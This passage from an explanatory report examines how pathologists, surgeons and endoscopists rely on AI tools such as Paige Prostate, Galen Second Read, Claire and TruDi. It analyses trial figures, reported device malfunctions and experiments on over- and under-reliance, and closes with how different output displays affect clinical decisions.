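More experienced participants relied less on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, or 0.18 between people with less than five years' experience and those with more than 15, though the first group had only two participants. Lower reliance isn't necessarily better, since an expert who discounts all advice also misses the correct advice. People who had been confident in their unaided answer relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt confident after seeing its advice had relied on it more.

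The experts saw a percentage, not a yes-or-no label, and could inspect the cells it was based on, but some still gave up correct judgements for wrong ones. Like the radiology experiment with probabilities, this is evidence that overreliance has causes other than yes-or-no labels. The experiment did not test whether a label would have made overreliance worse.

### What a pathologist sees in Paige Prostate

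Paige Prostate, a system that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies, shows a yes-or-no result. The FDA authorised it in September 2021, which the review *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* describes as a first for AI in digital pathology. The same review reports that, two months later, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence rated the evidence for the system as low to moderate and asked for studies on British patients.

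According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, a neural network analyses the scan of a whole slide, and a fixed threshold turns its output into "suspicious" or "not suspicious" for cancer. On a suspicious slide, the software also marks the single point with the highest estimated likelihood of cancer. On any other slide, the pathologist sees only "Not Suspicious for Cancer - Area of Interest Not Available". The software doesn't show its score, and it doesn't measure or grade the cancer.

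The instructions also require the pathologist to examine the entire slide and decide on "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer" (asking for more stains or another opinion) before switching on the AI's result. If the software finds the slide suspicious and the pathologist has not diagnosed cancer, it prompts them to look again, starting at the marked point. A pathologist who has already diagnosed cancer need not do anything more. This order makes it harder to use a negative AI result as a reason to skip a careful look.

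Tested alone on 728 slides, the software had a sensitivity of 94.5 percent and a specificity of 94.0 percent. Of the 17 cancers counted as failures, nine got the wrong label. The other eight got the right label, but the software marked the wrong point on the slide. A pathologist who sees healthy tissue at the marked point may dismiss a correct warning.

Paige Prostate's labels alone have likelihood ratios of about 16 for "suspicious" and about 0.03 for "not suspicious", compared with 1.2 and 0.47 for the hypothetical yes-or-no version of Claire. A pathologist therefore has good reason to take the labels seriously. However, the false alarms came from blur, pen marks and other artefacts, which a pathologist cannot identify from the label alone. The marked point may help, since a pathologist can see if it lies on a pen mark.

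### The reader study

Sixteen pathologists with a median of six years' experience read 527 slides, of which 171 contained cancer. About half of the cancers were at most half a millimetre across. For each slide, the pathologists recorded an answer on their own, then immediately saw the AI's result and answered again. The FDA counted both "cancer" and "defer" as positive.

Average sensitivity rose from 89.5 to 96.8 percent. Specificity rose from 88.4 to 89.5 percent, which could be due to chance. The two specialists in urological pathology gained 2.9 percentage points of sensitivity and the 14 generalists gained 8.0. One generalist's sensitivity rose from 73 to 97 percent. A company page, Tempus' *The landmark journey of Paige Prostate*, describes a tumour 0.2 mm across that 12 of the 16 pathologists called benign but all of them recognised with the AI.

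Without the AI, a typical pathologist called 18 of the 171 cancers benign. After seeing the AI's result, they changed about 13 of those answers, but nearly 11 of the 13 became "defer" and fewer than three became "cancer". The AI's result therefore mostly led them to seek more evidence before making a diagnosis. A surgeon can similarly take a small sample before making a larger cut, but not every operation allows it.

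At the error rates from the standalone test, the software would have marked about 21 benign slides as suspicious and about five cancers as not suspicious. After seeing its results, the average pathologist newly suspected six benign slides and dropped a correct suspicion on 0.75 cancers. If all those changes followed software errors, about three in ten false marks and one in seven misses changed a correct answer. By this rough estimate, the pathologists rejected most of the wrong verdicts, and the harm stayed small mainly because the software made so few errors.

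The study probably overstates the benefit to patients. A second look without AI might have found some of the missed cancers, but the study had no comparison group to test that. The pathologists also could not order the additional stains they would use in practice. One missed slide need not mean a missed diagnosis, because a patient typically has 12 to 14 biopsy samples and cancer often appears in several. The FDA therefore expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower than 7.3%".

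### A later product with a heat map

In January 2025, the FDA cleared Galen Second Read, a competing product that shows pathologists more information. It examines only biopsies that a pathologist has already called benign. If its score for a slide is above a threshold, it flags the slide and shows the pathologist the score and a heat map of the suspicious tissue. The Galen figures below come from the FDA's clearance document (2025).

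| | Paige Prostate | Galen Second Read |
|---|---|---|
| Shown on a suspicious slide | Label and one marked point | Flag, score and heat map |
| Shown on any other slide | "Not suspicious" message | No further output |
| Readers and slides | 16 readers, 527 slides | 12 readers, 772 slides |
| Sensitivity without and with AI | 89.5%, then 96.8% | 90.5%, then 93.9% |
| Specificity without and with AI | 88.4%, then 89.5% | 91.1%, then 87.9% |

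Galen's additional detail appears only on flagged slides, so it is no help when the software misses a cancer.

The score and heat map also did not make pathologists follow correct flags reliably. The pathologists had called cancerous slides benign in 113 readings, and they corrected 41 of those readings (36 percent) with the software's help. In an earlier test on biopsies that pathologists had called benign, the software flagged 81 percent of the slides with cancer. If it did about as well here, the pathologists saw a correct flag in about 90 of the 113 readings and dismissed more than half of those flags, which means they relied on the software too little and missed cancers it had found.

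The pathologists varied widely. Two of the twelve made 18 of the 41 corrections and 19 of the 36 new false alarms. Two others corrected none of their 11 missed cancers and raised one false alarm between them. This suggests that the pathologists differed more in how willing they were to accept a flag than in how well they could tell a right flag from a wrong one. If the heat map had made that distinction easy, some of them should have corrected many misses while raising few false alarms.

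The two studies do not show that the single marked point works better. Of the cancers they had first called benign, pathologists using Paige Prostate changed 74 percent to either "cancer" or "defer", but only 15 percent to "cancer". The studies used different software, slides and procedures, and neither compared two displays of the same model.

Small error rates add up when many of Galen's slide results are combined into one result per patient, as they do across the thousands of patches in one of Claire's scans. In the earlier test, the software correctly left 92 percent of healthy slides unflagged. But a patient has many slides, and 53 percent of the patients without cancer had at least one flag.

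### Paige Prostate in routine use

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,049 cases in which pathologists at three English hospitals used Paige Prostate. The paper's authors include employees of the manufacturer. The version tested also estimated the cancer's grade, on a scale from 1 to 5 that helps determine treatment.

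In one phase of the study, pathologists at two of the hospitals completed a report before they opened the AI's result, and most important disagreements went to a second pathologist. Of 386 cases, 21 changed, including five where the change could have affected treatment. Nineteen of the changes concerned the grade, and in about half of those the final grade matched neither the first pathologist's nor the AI's. Even then, the AI had been useful as a reason to ask a colleague. The safeguard was laborious, as the rules required a second opinion in 142 cases to produce the 21 changes. The third hospital gave up on this phase because it took too much time.

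In one case, knowing that an AI check would follow changed a pathologist's first reading. The pathologist noticed a tiny group of odd-looking cells, thought they were probably benign and considered ordering a special stain. Instead, the pathologist entered "benign" and expected the software to flag the spot if it needed the stain. The software flagged it, and the stain revealed cancer. Reading first without AI protects against overreliance only if people read as though no AI will follow. The case is a single anecdote, but surgeons could easily develop the same habit if software checked every margin after them.

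In the last phase, pathologists could open the AI's result whenever they liked, so there was no longer a separate first reading. Reports at one hospital arrived 30 hours sooner on average than before AI, and all three hospitals ordered fewer special stains. But this phase cannot measure overreliance, because Browning and colleagues judged the software against the final diagnosis, which the pathologist had made with its help. If both the software and the pathologist missed a cancer, the case would count as a correct negative.

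A smaller trial in Utrecht found similar savings. Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, assigned 82 patients to a workflow with or without the AI. Pathologists without it used special stains on every biopsy, while those with it ordered them for slides that looked negative and otherwise only as needed. The AI roughly halved the use of stains per cancer found. Pathologists felt confident in 80 percent of their diagnoses with it and 56 percent without it. Staining the slides that looked negative was a sensible precaution, since it provided independent evidence where a cancer could have been missed. It is unclear whether the added confidence was justified, because Rosbach's experts were also more confident when the AI shared their mistakes.

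### From the biopsy to the frozen section

The FDA's authorisations for Paige Prostate and Galen cover only prostate needle biopsies fixed in formalin and embedded in paraffin, so neither is authorised for frozen sections. The restriction makes sense because freezing can leave ice crystals, folds and uneven thickness in the tissue, and blur from uneven thickness caused some of Paige Prostate's false alarms even on ordinary slides. The AI systems for typing brain tumours during surgery do not use frozen sections.

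A pathologist who cannot interpret a frozen section can defer, telling the surgeon that the answer must wait for the slower method. An AI reading the same slide would need an equivalent. Galen has a partial one for poor images. It measures how much tissue the scan contains and how much of it is blurred, and calculates a cancer score only if both are within set limits. Paige's *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* describes a study in which the software had a third category, "out of distribution", for biopsies it could not place among familiar ones. The display the FDA authorised in 2021 has no such category. Sturgeon, the DNA-based system that can withhold a diagnosis, comes closest to deferring as a pathologist does.

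### When a verdict passes through two people

If a pathologist uses a yes-or-no AI on a frozen section, the software first reduces its score to a label. The pathologist then combines that label with their own impression and reports only "clear" or "not clear" to the surgeon. Information is lost at both steps, and the surgeon may not know that the first one took place.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pathologist reports a margin as clear whenever the chance of cancer is below 5 percent. They judge one margin to have a 2 percent chance of cancer and another to have a 30 percent chance. The AI shows "not suspicious" for both, and that label has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. The chance of cancer falls to 0.2 percent for the first margin and about 4 percent for the second, so the pathologist reports both as clear. Suppose also that a missed cancer at this site would do 30 times as much harm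 as a needless slice, so another slice is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above about 3 percent. The surgeon should take another slice at the second margin but not the first, but the pathologist's reports don't distinguish between them.

The situation is worse if the same freezing artefact has misled both the pathologist and the AI. The AI's label might have a likelihood ratio of only 0.5 on such tissue, which would leave the second margin with an 18 percent chance of cancer. A pathologist who trusted the AI's published accuracy would still call the margin clear. The surgeon can't correct for this overreliance, because the pathologist reports the result as an expert opinion.

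A pathologist, however, has evidence that the software lacks, and the surgeon can ask them how sure they are, where the doubtful cells lie and whether they would have given the same answer without the AI. Their answers could recover much of the information missing from the two labels, provided that the pathologist formed an opinion before seeing the software's result and still remembers it. None of these studies examined how surgeons used a pathologist's answer during an operation, so it remains untested how often surgeons would ask these questions and whether asking would change what they cut.

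## What has been observed in operating and endoscopy rooms

The fullest record of surgeons using AI advice in real operations comes from the trial that led to Claire's approval. The FDA's summary gives totals for the algorithm's marks, the surgeons' decisions and the pathologists' findings on more than 1,300 breast margins, so readers can compare the surgeons' decisions with what the algorithm would have done alone. But the trial was not designed to measure overreliance, and no surgeons read the scans without AI.

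### How the Claire trial worked

Surgeons at 11 American sites first did their usual operation, removing the tumour, checking the tissue by touch, X-ray or other standard methods, and taking further slices wherever they were worried. In nearly all cases, the team learned whether the patient was in the device or control group only after the surgeon had declared this operation complete. In the device group, the surgeon then scanned the tissue with the device, Claire, and could take up to two more slices on each side of the cavity, with a limit of six in all.

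The main analysis covers the 206 patients in the device group whose surgeons used the final version of the algorithm. After the standard operation, 35 of them had at least one positive margin that the surgeon had missed, and 28 still did after the surgeons used Claire. The device therefore helped to clear seven patients, or 3.4 percent of the group (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 6.9 percent). However, 67 patients, about a third of the group, had at least one needless slice because of the device, though 173 of the 206 had already had one during the standard operation.

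Because the device could only add slices, the number of patients with a missed positive margin could fall but not rise. Even a useless device would have helped a little if it had made surgeons cut more. The surgeons took 115 extra slices with Claire. If they had spread these at random over the roughly 1,230 margins left after the standard operation, they would have cleared about two patients, assuming one slice is enough to clear a margin. That is about 1 percent of the group, the same benefit the device had to exceed for the trial to succeed. The actual number was seven, clearly better than two, so the surgeons were not cutting at random, but the trial's threshold for success was low.

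The main comparison was within the device group and did not use the control group. The FDA says only that fewer positive margins "could potentially reduce" second operations.

### 970 flagged margins and 121 decisions

The FDA also reports how surgeons and the algorithm classified each margin after the standard operation, including the new surfaces of slices taken with the device. Of the 1,330 scanned margins, 65 had cancer. As in the earlier calculation, the algorithm "flags" a margin if it marks any spot on it, so the last two rows show what a yes-or-no version of Claire would have done.

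| | Margins called positive | With cancer (of 65) | Healthy (of 1,265) | Share of calls correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons using Claire | 121 | 16 | 105 | 13% |
| Algorithm alone, lower threshold | 970 | 55 | 915 | 6% |
| Algorithm alone, higher threshold | 388 | 28 | 360 | 7% |

The surgeons identified fewer cancers than the algorithm did at either threshold. One explanation is underreliance. If every surgeon used the lower threshold, they must have dismissed correct marks on at least 39 margins with cancer, and if every surgeon used the higher one, on at least 12. This would be expected from the cry wolf effect, since more than nine in ten flagged margins were healthy and surgeons had practised with the device before the trial. Each mark also contradicted the surgeon's judgement, made minutes earlier, that the operation was complete.

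The other explanation is that the surgeons were filtering the marks sensibly, which is the job the manufacturer gives them. Their calls were right about twice as often as the algorithm's flags. Picking 121 of the flagged margins at random would have found seven cancers at the lower threshold or nine at the higher one, instead of 16. The surgeons using the device had a d′ (the signal detection measure of discrimination) of about 0.7, compared with about 0.4 for the algorithm's flags. They were evidently telling some correct marks from incorrect ones, or seeing cancer in the scans themselves.

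Surgeons can be good at telling correct flags from false ones and still act on too few of them. Whether these surgeons acted on too few depends on how bad it is to miss a positive margin compared with taking a needless slice. At the higher threshold, acting on every flag would have caught 12 more positive margins but led to 255 more needless slices. At the lower threshold, it would have caught 39 more but led to 810 more needless slices. Both work out to about 21 needless slices for each additional positive margin caught, so the surgeons did better than they would have by acting on every flag, unless missing a positive margin is more than about 21 times as bad as taking a needless slice.

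The average slice taken with the device was about 5 cubic centimetres, so the 21 slices in that ratio come to about 105 cubic centimetres, more than the 74 the average patient lost in the entire operation. Some patients might still accept this trade, because the needless slices would be spread over many women and each cancer caught might spare one of them a second operation. But a surgeon who refuses it is not obviously relying too little on the device.

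The surgeons also seem to have treated the device's warnings much as they treated their own suspicions. During the standard operation they called 508 margins positive, and 57 of those had cancer, or about eight false calls for every correct one. With Claire, the ratio was between six and seven to one. These averages do not show how much risk a surgeon would tolerate at the most doubtful margin, but they do not suggest that surgeons held the AI to a stricter standard than their own judgment.

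On balance, the figures suggest that the surgeons filtered the algorithm's output sensibly, although they may still have filtered out too much. If they had kept the same d′ and accepted as many false alarms as the algorithm raises at the higher threshold, the signal detection model predicts that they would have found about 36 of the 65 cancers, compared with the algorithm's 28. They would have taken about 255 more needless slices to find 20 more cancers than they did, or about 13 slices for each extra cancer.

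Several missing facts prevent a firmer conclusion. The summary does not give the display setting that surgeons used, so some may have turned the AI off rather than ignored it. It also does not match the surgeons' calls to the algorithm's marks, so some of the 16 cancers may have been on unmarked margins. No group read the scans unaided, so it is unclear whether the marks led surgeons to those cancers or the scans alone would have been enough. The pathology is also incomplete. At least six patients had cancer in extra slices that count as needless, although the pathologist had found none at the margin beneath.

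The 105 false calls are weak evidence of overreliance. Each was a commission error if the surgeon was following a mark, but surgeons who deferred to the device would have cut far more often, because the algorithm flagged 28 or 72 percent of healthy margins and the surgeons called only 8 percent of them positive.

### Why the trial could not detect false reassurance

A surgeon who feels a firm spot and plans to take another slice might skip it if the scan shows no marks. The trial prevented this by requiring surgeons to take every planned slice before seeing the scan. The rule protected patients and meant that any change after the scan could be attributed to the device. But it also kept the trial from testing the type of error that the radiology experiments suggest is hardest to resist, in which a reader drops a correct suspicion because the AI has marked nothing.

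The FDA mentions the risk that surgeons might override suspicious findings from standard methods. To limit this risk, it relies on training and on labelling that tells surgeons to use Claire to "rule in" disease they have missed, and never to "rule out" disease they suspect. It also acknowledges that surgeons outside the trial may use the device at the same time as their standard checks, in which case they would see the green outline while still deciding where to cut.

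Subtracting the figures for the final margins from those for all margins gives an estimate of the risk of relying on the marks. Almost all the remaining margins are ones over which the surgeons had already taken another slice during the standard operation. The algorithm assessed 55 such margins with cancer and would have left four unmarked at the lower threshold and 29 at the higher one. If surgeons had cancelled every planned slice that had no mark, they could have left up to 29 positive margins in place, compared with the 16 they identified with the device's help.

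The same policy would have prevented up to 77 unnecessary slices at the lower threshold and 287 at the higher one. At the higher threshold, it would have avoided removing about ten slices of healthy tissue for each cancer left behind. A surgeon would notice the benefit immediately, because each cancelled slice preserves tissue and shortens the operation, but would learn about a missed cancer only from the pathology report days later. To follow the labelling, surgeons therefore have to resist using the device in a way that will usually seem to have worked.

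Surgeons did not learn a patient's group until the end, so that knowing Claire would follow could not change how they operated. This precaution could work only partly, because two patients were assigned to the device for every one assigned to the control group, and surgeons therefore knew that a second check was likely. The English pathologist who entered "benign" and waited for the software to object had a similar reason to relax. If surgeons relaxed too, both groups would have been affected equally, and comparing them would not reveal it.

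### Yes-or-no answers in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy offers evidence from live procedures in which the AI gives one of two labels. Software can label a small polyp "neoplastic", meaning that it could develop into cancer, or "non-neoplastic", and a pathologist can then check the label. The endoscopists tested are mostly gastroenterologists rather than surgeons, but they also work from a camera picture with both hands occupied and decide on the spot whether to remove tissue.

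*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence–Based Optical Diagnosis of Neoplastic Polyps during Colonoscopy* (Barua, Wieszczy and colleagues, 2022) covers 892 polyps of at most 5 mm in 518 patients. Sensitivity for neoplastic polyps was 88.4 percent by eye and 90.4 percent with the software, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity rose from 83.1 to 85.9 percent. The share of judgements that endoscopists made with high confidence rose much more, from 74 percent by eye to 93 percent with the software.

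The software thus made endoscopists much more confident but at best slightly more accurate. They removed every polyp in the study, so no patient's care depended on the label. In practice, such software is meant to let endoscopists leave harmless polyps in place or discard them without sending them to a pathologist, but only when they are confident. If their confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy, they would skip the pathologist's check more often.

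In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence vs Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps*, Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned patients to diagnosis by the software alone or by an endoscopist who had seen the software's diagnosis. The software alone was right about 77 percent of the time and the endoscopists about 72 percent. The gap could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the endoscopists' own judgement improved on the software's diagnoses. The theory predicts this result when the person and the software look at the same picture and the person cannot tell which of the software's diagnoses are doubtful.

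*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of dependence at four centres in Poland. It compared colonoscopies that experienced endoscopists performed without AI before and after their centres introduced software that points out polyps. The share of these colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4 percent of 795 to 22.4 percent of 648.

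The endoscopists may have lost the habit of searching the whole picture once software did it for them. But the study was observational, and the patients or the workload might also have changed over those months. Loss of unaided skill also differs from overreliance on a wrong verdict, since the endoscopists had no verdict on the screen to rely on. Losing that skill matters for surgeons mainly when the system is unavailable, as it was in two of the eight planned operations in London, and when they need an independent opinion to compare with the AI's.

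### An alarm that anaesthetists often ignored

The Hypotension Prediction Index, the low-blood-pressure warning that did well in the HYPE trial, showed no such benefit in a larger pilot trial with 214 patients. Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues (2020) report in *Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension during Moderate- to High-risk Noncardiac Surgery* that clinicians gave no treatment after about half of the alerts. They suggest that the warning came too late, the treatment instructions were too complicated, or clinicians ignored the alerts.

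The anaesthetists may have lost little by this apparent underreliance. Mulder and colleagues (2024) found that a plain alarm on the average arterial pressure predicted low pressure as well as the index did. Anaesthetists already monitor that pressure, so if the index mostly repeats it, an alert deserves little extra weight. The index is a number with an alarm limit rather than a yes-or-no label, so these trials also show that displaying a score is not enough to get people to act on a warning.

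### The reports about TruDi

The most serious allegations concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's sinuses. Its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the software. In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of what followed, which Tuoi Tre News reprinted as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

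In the roughly three years the system was on the market before the change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly when the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two other patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

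Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any injury. It said the reports showed only that surgeons had been using the system when something went wrong. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits, which were ongoing when Reuters published.

The rise from eight reports to more than 100 cannot show that AI caused the injuries. Nobody has published the number of operations in each period, and a system used ten times as often would produce more reports even if it were just as safe. The FDA warns that its reports are often incomplete and that several can describe the same incident. A malfunction also may not involve the AI. Acclarent said the new software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. But most of the alleged errors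 concern the position of the instrument, which a navigation system has to work out with or without machine learning.

The same surgeon performed the operations in both stroke cases, so the cases are not independent. He had also been a paid consultant to Acclarent. According to one lawsuit, he had warned the company about problems with the technology and the company had aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of it. Reuters could not establish whether he gave the warning, and a court order prevented it from seeing the supporting documents.

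Overreliance would be even harder to establish than causation. An investigator would have to know what the screen showed, whether it was wrong, whether the surgeon acted on it, and whether other evidence should have warned them. A lawyer for one of the patients told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is accurate, he may have trusted a wrong position on the screen, or lost track of his position while the screen showed it correctly. If a system has been accurate in every previous operation and the camera shows no landmark, a surgeon who follows the system may be relying on it to the right degree and still injure the patient.

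### What surgeons expect

In a survey on robotic surgery, *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, 75.5 percent of respondents expressed confidence in relying on clinically validated AI tools, but 79.2 percent had never used one during an operation, so most were not answering from experience. They rated anatomy recognition as the most useful function and help with decisions near the bottom, though most still thought it useful. Surgeons may therefore be warier of being given a verdict than of being shown an outline of the anatomy, but the survey recorded only stated preferences and did not test which outputs surgeons would follow.

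Expectations can also exceed what a system does. A study published in *JAMA Surgery* in January 2026 examined the Operating Room Black Box, which records operations, flags unusual ones for review and checks whether teams follow the safety checklist. It does not advise the surgeon during the operation. *Gaps Between Surgeon Expectations and Real-World Effects of Intraoperative Artificial Intelligence* (Maikhuri, 2026) summarises interviews with 30 surgeons and 17 people who had led its introduction at three large academic centres. They had found that the model needed much more training before it was usable, that data on operations were slow and difficult to retrieve, and that the system had little ability to predict complications. It had also led to few academic publications or similar results.

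In the study, 57 percent of the surgeons were neutral about the technology, 37 percent favourable and 7 percent negative. Courtney Balentine, one of the study's authors, describes in HCPLive's *Bringing AI to the OR* an attitude of "It's AI, so it must do everything", which persisted even at hospitals that had invested heavily in explaining the system. Surgeons with that attitude would probably trust a new verdict too much at first. These surgeons could tell when the system fell short, because a search that returns nothing useful is an obvious failure, whereas a wrong "not suspicious" looks the same as a right one.

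*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that surgeons may accept a wrong AI recommendation without enough scrutiny. For *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues showed videos of GoNoGoNet to operating-room staff, including ten surgeons and two trainees, and interviewed them about it. One surgeon asked whether a colleague might be "falsely reassured" by a Go zone in the wrong place and cut the bile duct.

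Another surgeon in those interviews saw the system as a safeguard for simple operations, when a surgeon might be "pretty much on autopilot" and a warning could make them slow down. Such a warning would help if it came, but a surgeon who counts on it has less reason to stay alert, and research on complacency suggests that people in that position check less. The system could therefore make inattention more common as well as help inattentive surgeons, and an interview cannot show which effect would be larger.

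The staff also disagreed about whether using AI would protect a surgeon in court or increase the surgeon's liability if the patient was harmed.

### Experiments on surgeons and wrong advice

There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers deliberately gave practising surgeons wrong AI advice during a real or simulated operation and measured how often they followed it. Surgery therefore seems to lack the kind of evidence that radiology has from experiments with planted errors. A few experiments come close in some respects.

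The largest study, *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* (Ryu, Kamada and colleagues, 2026), tested correct advice. It randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch five short videos of real bowel operations with or without Eureka, the system that tints anatomy on the screen. (The paper lists Eureka's manufacturer among its affiliations.) In two videos the operating surgeon had injured a ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder, and in one the pancreas. The other two showed no injury. Viewers could not rewind, and clicked when they thought something had gone wrong.

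| Injury in the video | Recognised without AI | Recognised with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | 22.7% | 40.0% |
| Ureter, difficult operation | 28.0% | 50.7% |
| Pancreas | 70.7% | 77.3% |

The colours clearly helped with the ureters, and surgeons who saw them did not report more injuries in videos that had none. Yet with the ureter highlighted, 60 percent of the surgeons still missed the injury in the routine operation and 49 percent missed it in the difficult one. Only about one in five identified it while it was happening. Eureka shows where the organ is, but the surgeon still has to notice that an instrument has damaged it. The improvement for the pancreas could be due to chance.

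Results from the pancreas video weakly suggest that experts might do worse with the overlay. Among surgeons without an advanced certificate in keyhole surgery, recognition rose from 63 percent without the overlay to 81 percent with it. Among those with the certificate, it was 85 percent without the overlay and 70 percent with it. The second comparison involves only 53 surgeons, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody had deliberately put errors in the overlay, so even a real decline would more likely reflect distraction than trust in bad advice.

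Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) set their study, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, in the emergency department, but 20 of the 35 participants worked in surgery, most of them as residents. Participants heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds on an injured child and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. For half of the 12 patients, a simulated AI showed a summary of the findings and then, after the report, a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

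In 71 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared while participants were still working. They had already chosen the right answer in 31 of these, and they abandoned it only twice. In another 12, they first answered after seeing the wrong recommendation, and six of those answers were wrong. Participants without AI were right only about 55 percent of the time, so this is no worse than one would expect without advice. Correct recommendations had more influence, though not much. Participants who had chosen a wrong answer before seeing a correct recommendation switched to the right one in 15 of 66 cases.

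These clinicians relied on the advice too little, but they still made better decisions with the summary and recommendations than without AI. Timing probably explains some of their resistance. The recommendation came last, when most had made up their minds, and in about a third of the decisions they had moved on before it appeared. Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations. The clinicians could also see the findings behind each recommendation, which a yes-or-no answer alone would have hidden. Surgeons who see an AI's label before forming a view of the tissue might be much easier to mislead. One surgical resident suspected as much, saying they "may be more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency.

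*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistants* (Nelson, Kas and colleagues, 2025) also reports a surgical skills experiment with imperfect guidance, but its participants were beginners. Over five weekly sessions, 24 people aged 18 to 25 steered a simulated camera with a mouse and keyboard. One group had no help, another saw the scene from a second viewpoint, and a third had a guide that showed which movements to make. Both kinds of help were imperfect because the system's estimate of the target's angle contained random errors. In the last session, everyone worked without help.

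Nelson and colleagues found no significant reliance on the guide, but with eight people in each group, the experiment could have missed a large effect. In the final session, people who had trained with the guide moved the camera along paths 2.75 times as long as the ideal, compared with 1.57 times for those who had trained with the second viewpoint. This statistically significant difference suggests that people learn more from extra information than from instructions. The planted errors were a weak test of overreliance, because only large ones would have kept a participant from completing the task.

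Some evidence that surgeons accept wrong advice comes from written cases. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which Leon and colleagues had surgeons rate five language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery scenarios. The surgeons could revise their ratings after seeing answers written by experts. They changed 7.6 percent of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6 percent in the other direction, so their first ratings had more often been too generous than too harsh. Leon and colleagues conclude that surgeons tend to accept reasoning that is plausible but wrong. However, some of the revisions may reflect deference to the experts rather than earlier overreliance on the AI. The study also differed from the use of yes-or-no outputs during surgery, because the surgeons had time to read, were not operating on a patient,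 and saw the models' reasons at length.

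## What happens when the display shows more than a verdict

Most of the experiments on clinicians tested only one way of showing an AI's output, so their results don't show whether another display would have prevented the mistakes. Fewer experiments compared displays, and none of their participants, who were physicians or volunteers without medical training, was operating on a patient. Designers of surgical displays have few examples to copy. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers on interfaces for health professionals. The interfaces supported risk screening, clinical diagnosis, diagnosis from tissue and treatment planning, but not operations in progress.

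### Probabilities for several diagnoses

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) was an early test in dermatology of what happens when a display merges several diagnoses into one figure. The 302 participants came from 41 countries, and more than half were qualified dermatologists. They chose among seven diagnoses for magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions. Three of the conditions were malignant or could become so, and four were benign. Participants first answered alone, taking 5.6 seconds on average, and then again with help from a neural network.

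| What participants saw | Effect on accuracy | Time for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| One probability of malignancy | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |

The second row shows the drawback of merging seven diagnoses into two groups when the user must choose among all seven. A malignancy figure of 84 percent leaves three diagnoses open, and a low figure leaves four. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that the single figure may still suit a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy, so the experiment does not show that a surgeon deciding whether to cut needs seven numbers. It also did not test a binary output, because participants could see a malignancy score rather than only a yes or no.

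When people saw the seven probabilities, they became about as accurate as the network, which was right 77.7 percent of the time when each diagnosis counted equally. Participants who disagreed with the network's first choice tended to keep their own answer if the network ranked it second or third, so they were not simply copying it. Experts gained 13 percentage points in accuracy on lesions they were unsure about and nothing on those they were confident about.

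The longer list did not protect participants from wrong advice. In a further test with 155 participants, the researchers rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. The network's real output had raised accuracy by a median of 9.5 points, but the altered output lowered it by 6.3 points and affected participants at every level of experience. This was a severe test, because a rearranged list can show as high a probability for its top diagnosis as a genuine one.

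Later research confirms that AI support helps clinicians assess skin lesions, but provides less evidence about the display. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 12 studies in which AI support improved sensitivity and specificity, with the largest gains among non-dermatologists.

In surgery, a list of probabilities would suit tumour typing best, because there are many types and the team has already waited for the result. Suppose the system gives 40 percent to type A, 35 percent to type B and 25 percent to type C, and both A and B justify a riskier attempt at complete removal. The chance that the riskier operation is justified is then 75 percent, even though no single type is above 40 percent. A display could add the probabilities of the types that call for the same operation and show the surgeon the total. A breast margin either contains cancer or does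 not, so the display would have only one probability to show.

### Confidence figures

A confidence figure beside each verdict should help the surgeon see which verdicts to doubt. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested this in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* with 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, who classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images without AI and then ten with each of four displays. The first display showed only the AI's label, and the later ones added probabilities, the tumour's location, and areas of high and low confidence.

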